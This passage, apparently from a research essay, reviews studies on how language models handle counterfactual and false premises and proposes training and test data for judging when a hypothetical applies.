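This training could also make a model worse at answering hypothetical questions. The questions in this experiment were all sincere, so ignoring the planted answer never made a response worse. A model that learns to ignore what users say about the facts might also ignore an imaginary limit when a user asks for an arrival time under it. Carryover would fall, but so would frame compliance, as with the invented remedy A. The training set would need in-frame questions to prevent this.

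### Ignoring a premise or applying it everywhere

Training a model to follow false premises can lead it to apply them where they are irrelevant. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, studied questions such as "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. It can fail by ignoring the premise and answering "France". It can also overfit to the premise and let it change unrelated answers. For example, supposing that New York is in Canada should not change the answer that the Eiffel Tower is in France.

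Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 to assume that one event causes another, then gave them yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. When the assumption agreed with the models' existing knowledge, they scored between 90 and 100 percent. When it added something new, such as heavy rain making a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, they scored between 60 and 75 percent. When it contradicted their existing knowledge, accuracy fell close to 50 percent, the score expected from guessing.

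Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples with written explanations raised its accuracy on new information to about 90 percent but helped only slightly with contradictions. GPT-4o also improved when the assumption was irrelevant, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got worse in those cases.

Some of the contradictory questions are hard to grade. In one example, the model must assume that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, then answer whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. A careful person might say no, because cacti don't thrive in heavy rain even if the desert is larger. Part of the apparent resistance to false premises could therefore be reasonable disagreement about what follows from them.

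Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch to see what fine-tuning does without the influence of a commercial model's earlier training. The models learned an invented network of linked facts until they could combine two facts they had never seen together. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on equal numbers of three kinds of question. Some had a premise that changed the first of the two facts needed, as in "If Paris was in Spain, what language would be spoken in Paris?" Others had a premise that changed the second, as in the question about Italy. The rest had an irrelevant premise.

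The models first learned to repeat whatever the premise had introduced. That works for the question about Italy, where the premise contains the right answer, so accuracy on such questions rose quickly, though it later fell. The models never did well when the premise was irrelevant, even though it was irrelevant in a third of the training examples. Balanced data therefore does not guarantee that a model will learn when a premise applies.

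The paper appears to be a later version of *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge*, and it repeats the conclusion that fine-tuning can degrade stored knowledge. The evidence is indirect, mainly low scores on questions with an irrelevant premise, where the model should have answered from its stored facts. A model could fail those questions because it has lost the facts, or because it still has them but wrongly applies the premise. Asking the same questions without a premise would help show which explanation is right, but Yamin and colleagues don't report such a test.

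The small models reached 100 percent accuracy when fine-tuned to spell out the intermediate steps of ordinary factual questions. The problem therefore came from practising with false premises, since fine-tuning itself didn't destroy the facts or the models' ability to combine them.

When Yamin and colleagues mixed the counterfactual examples into the original training instead of adding them afterwards, accuracy approached 100 percent even on the worst of the three kinds of question. The models learned even faster when a special marker preceded each counterfactual example, which suggests that labels like "suppose" could help. However, only a model's developer can change its original training, and the invented network of facts used in the study is much tidier than human knowledge.

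### Data for a direct test

Each of these experiments covers only part of the problem. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* includes withdrawals but no conflict with real-world knowledge, *Pigeonholing* includes sincere questions but no suppositions, and the counterfactual questions introduce a hypothetical that the user never ends. A direct test needs conversations in which a user opens a hypothetical, works inside it and leaves it, with both sincere questions and questions meant to be answered within the hypothetical at each stage.

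The next table shows four questions about the fast driver's trip and the correct answers before and after the user writes "That's the end of the imaginary trip."

| Question | While the hypothetical is open | After it closes |
|---|---|---|
| "Do German motorways really have a general limit?" | No | No |
| "Under the limit we assumed, when do I arrive?" | 14:51 | 14:51 |
| "When do I arrive?" | 14:51 | 13:30 |
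| "How far along the route is the fuel stop?" | 300 km | 300 km |

Only the arrival time in the third row changes, so a model that switches its answer whenever a hypothetical ends gets the other rows wrong. A model that always answers from the premise, or always from reality, also gets at least one answer wrong. The slow driver's version should accompany this conversation because its third answer stays at 14:51.

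Some examples should use suppositions that happen to be true. If the user supposes that the advisory speed on the German autobahn is 130 km/h and later asks what it really is, the right answer is still 130 km/h. A model trained only on false suppositions might learn to contradict whatever the user supposed, and these examples would reveal this.

The conversations should also end in different ways, including explicit closing sentences, retractions, plain changes of subject and returns to a closed hypothetical. The data should include both short and long exchanges, since repeated errors did more damage than single ones in Nam and colleagues' experiments. Each conversation should keep the model's own earlier replies, as in the withdrawal experiments.

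With 250 premises, four questions per premise and two stages, the training set would have 2,000 examples. That is more than the 500 or 1,000 per task that produced large gains in the withdrawal experiments, but still small, so size is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Writing varied premises and checking the answers would take more work. Most answers are short facts or times that a program can mark, so the same data could also be used for reinforcement learning.

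The test set should contain subjects and kinds of frame that the training set leaves out. A developer might train on travel plans and budgets, then test on stories, debates and chemistry. A test with only new speed limits and routes could show a 40-point improvement even if the model improved by only a few points on stories.

Before and after training, the developer should measure carryover, frame compliance, and accuracy on the same factual questions in conversations that never contained a premise. A drop in that accuracy would mean that the training had damaged the model's knowledge, which the other two measures are not designed to detect.
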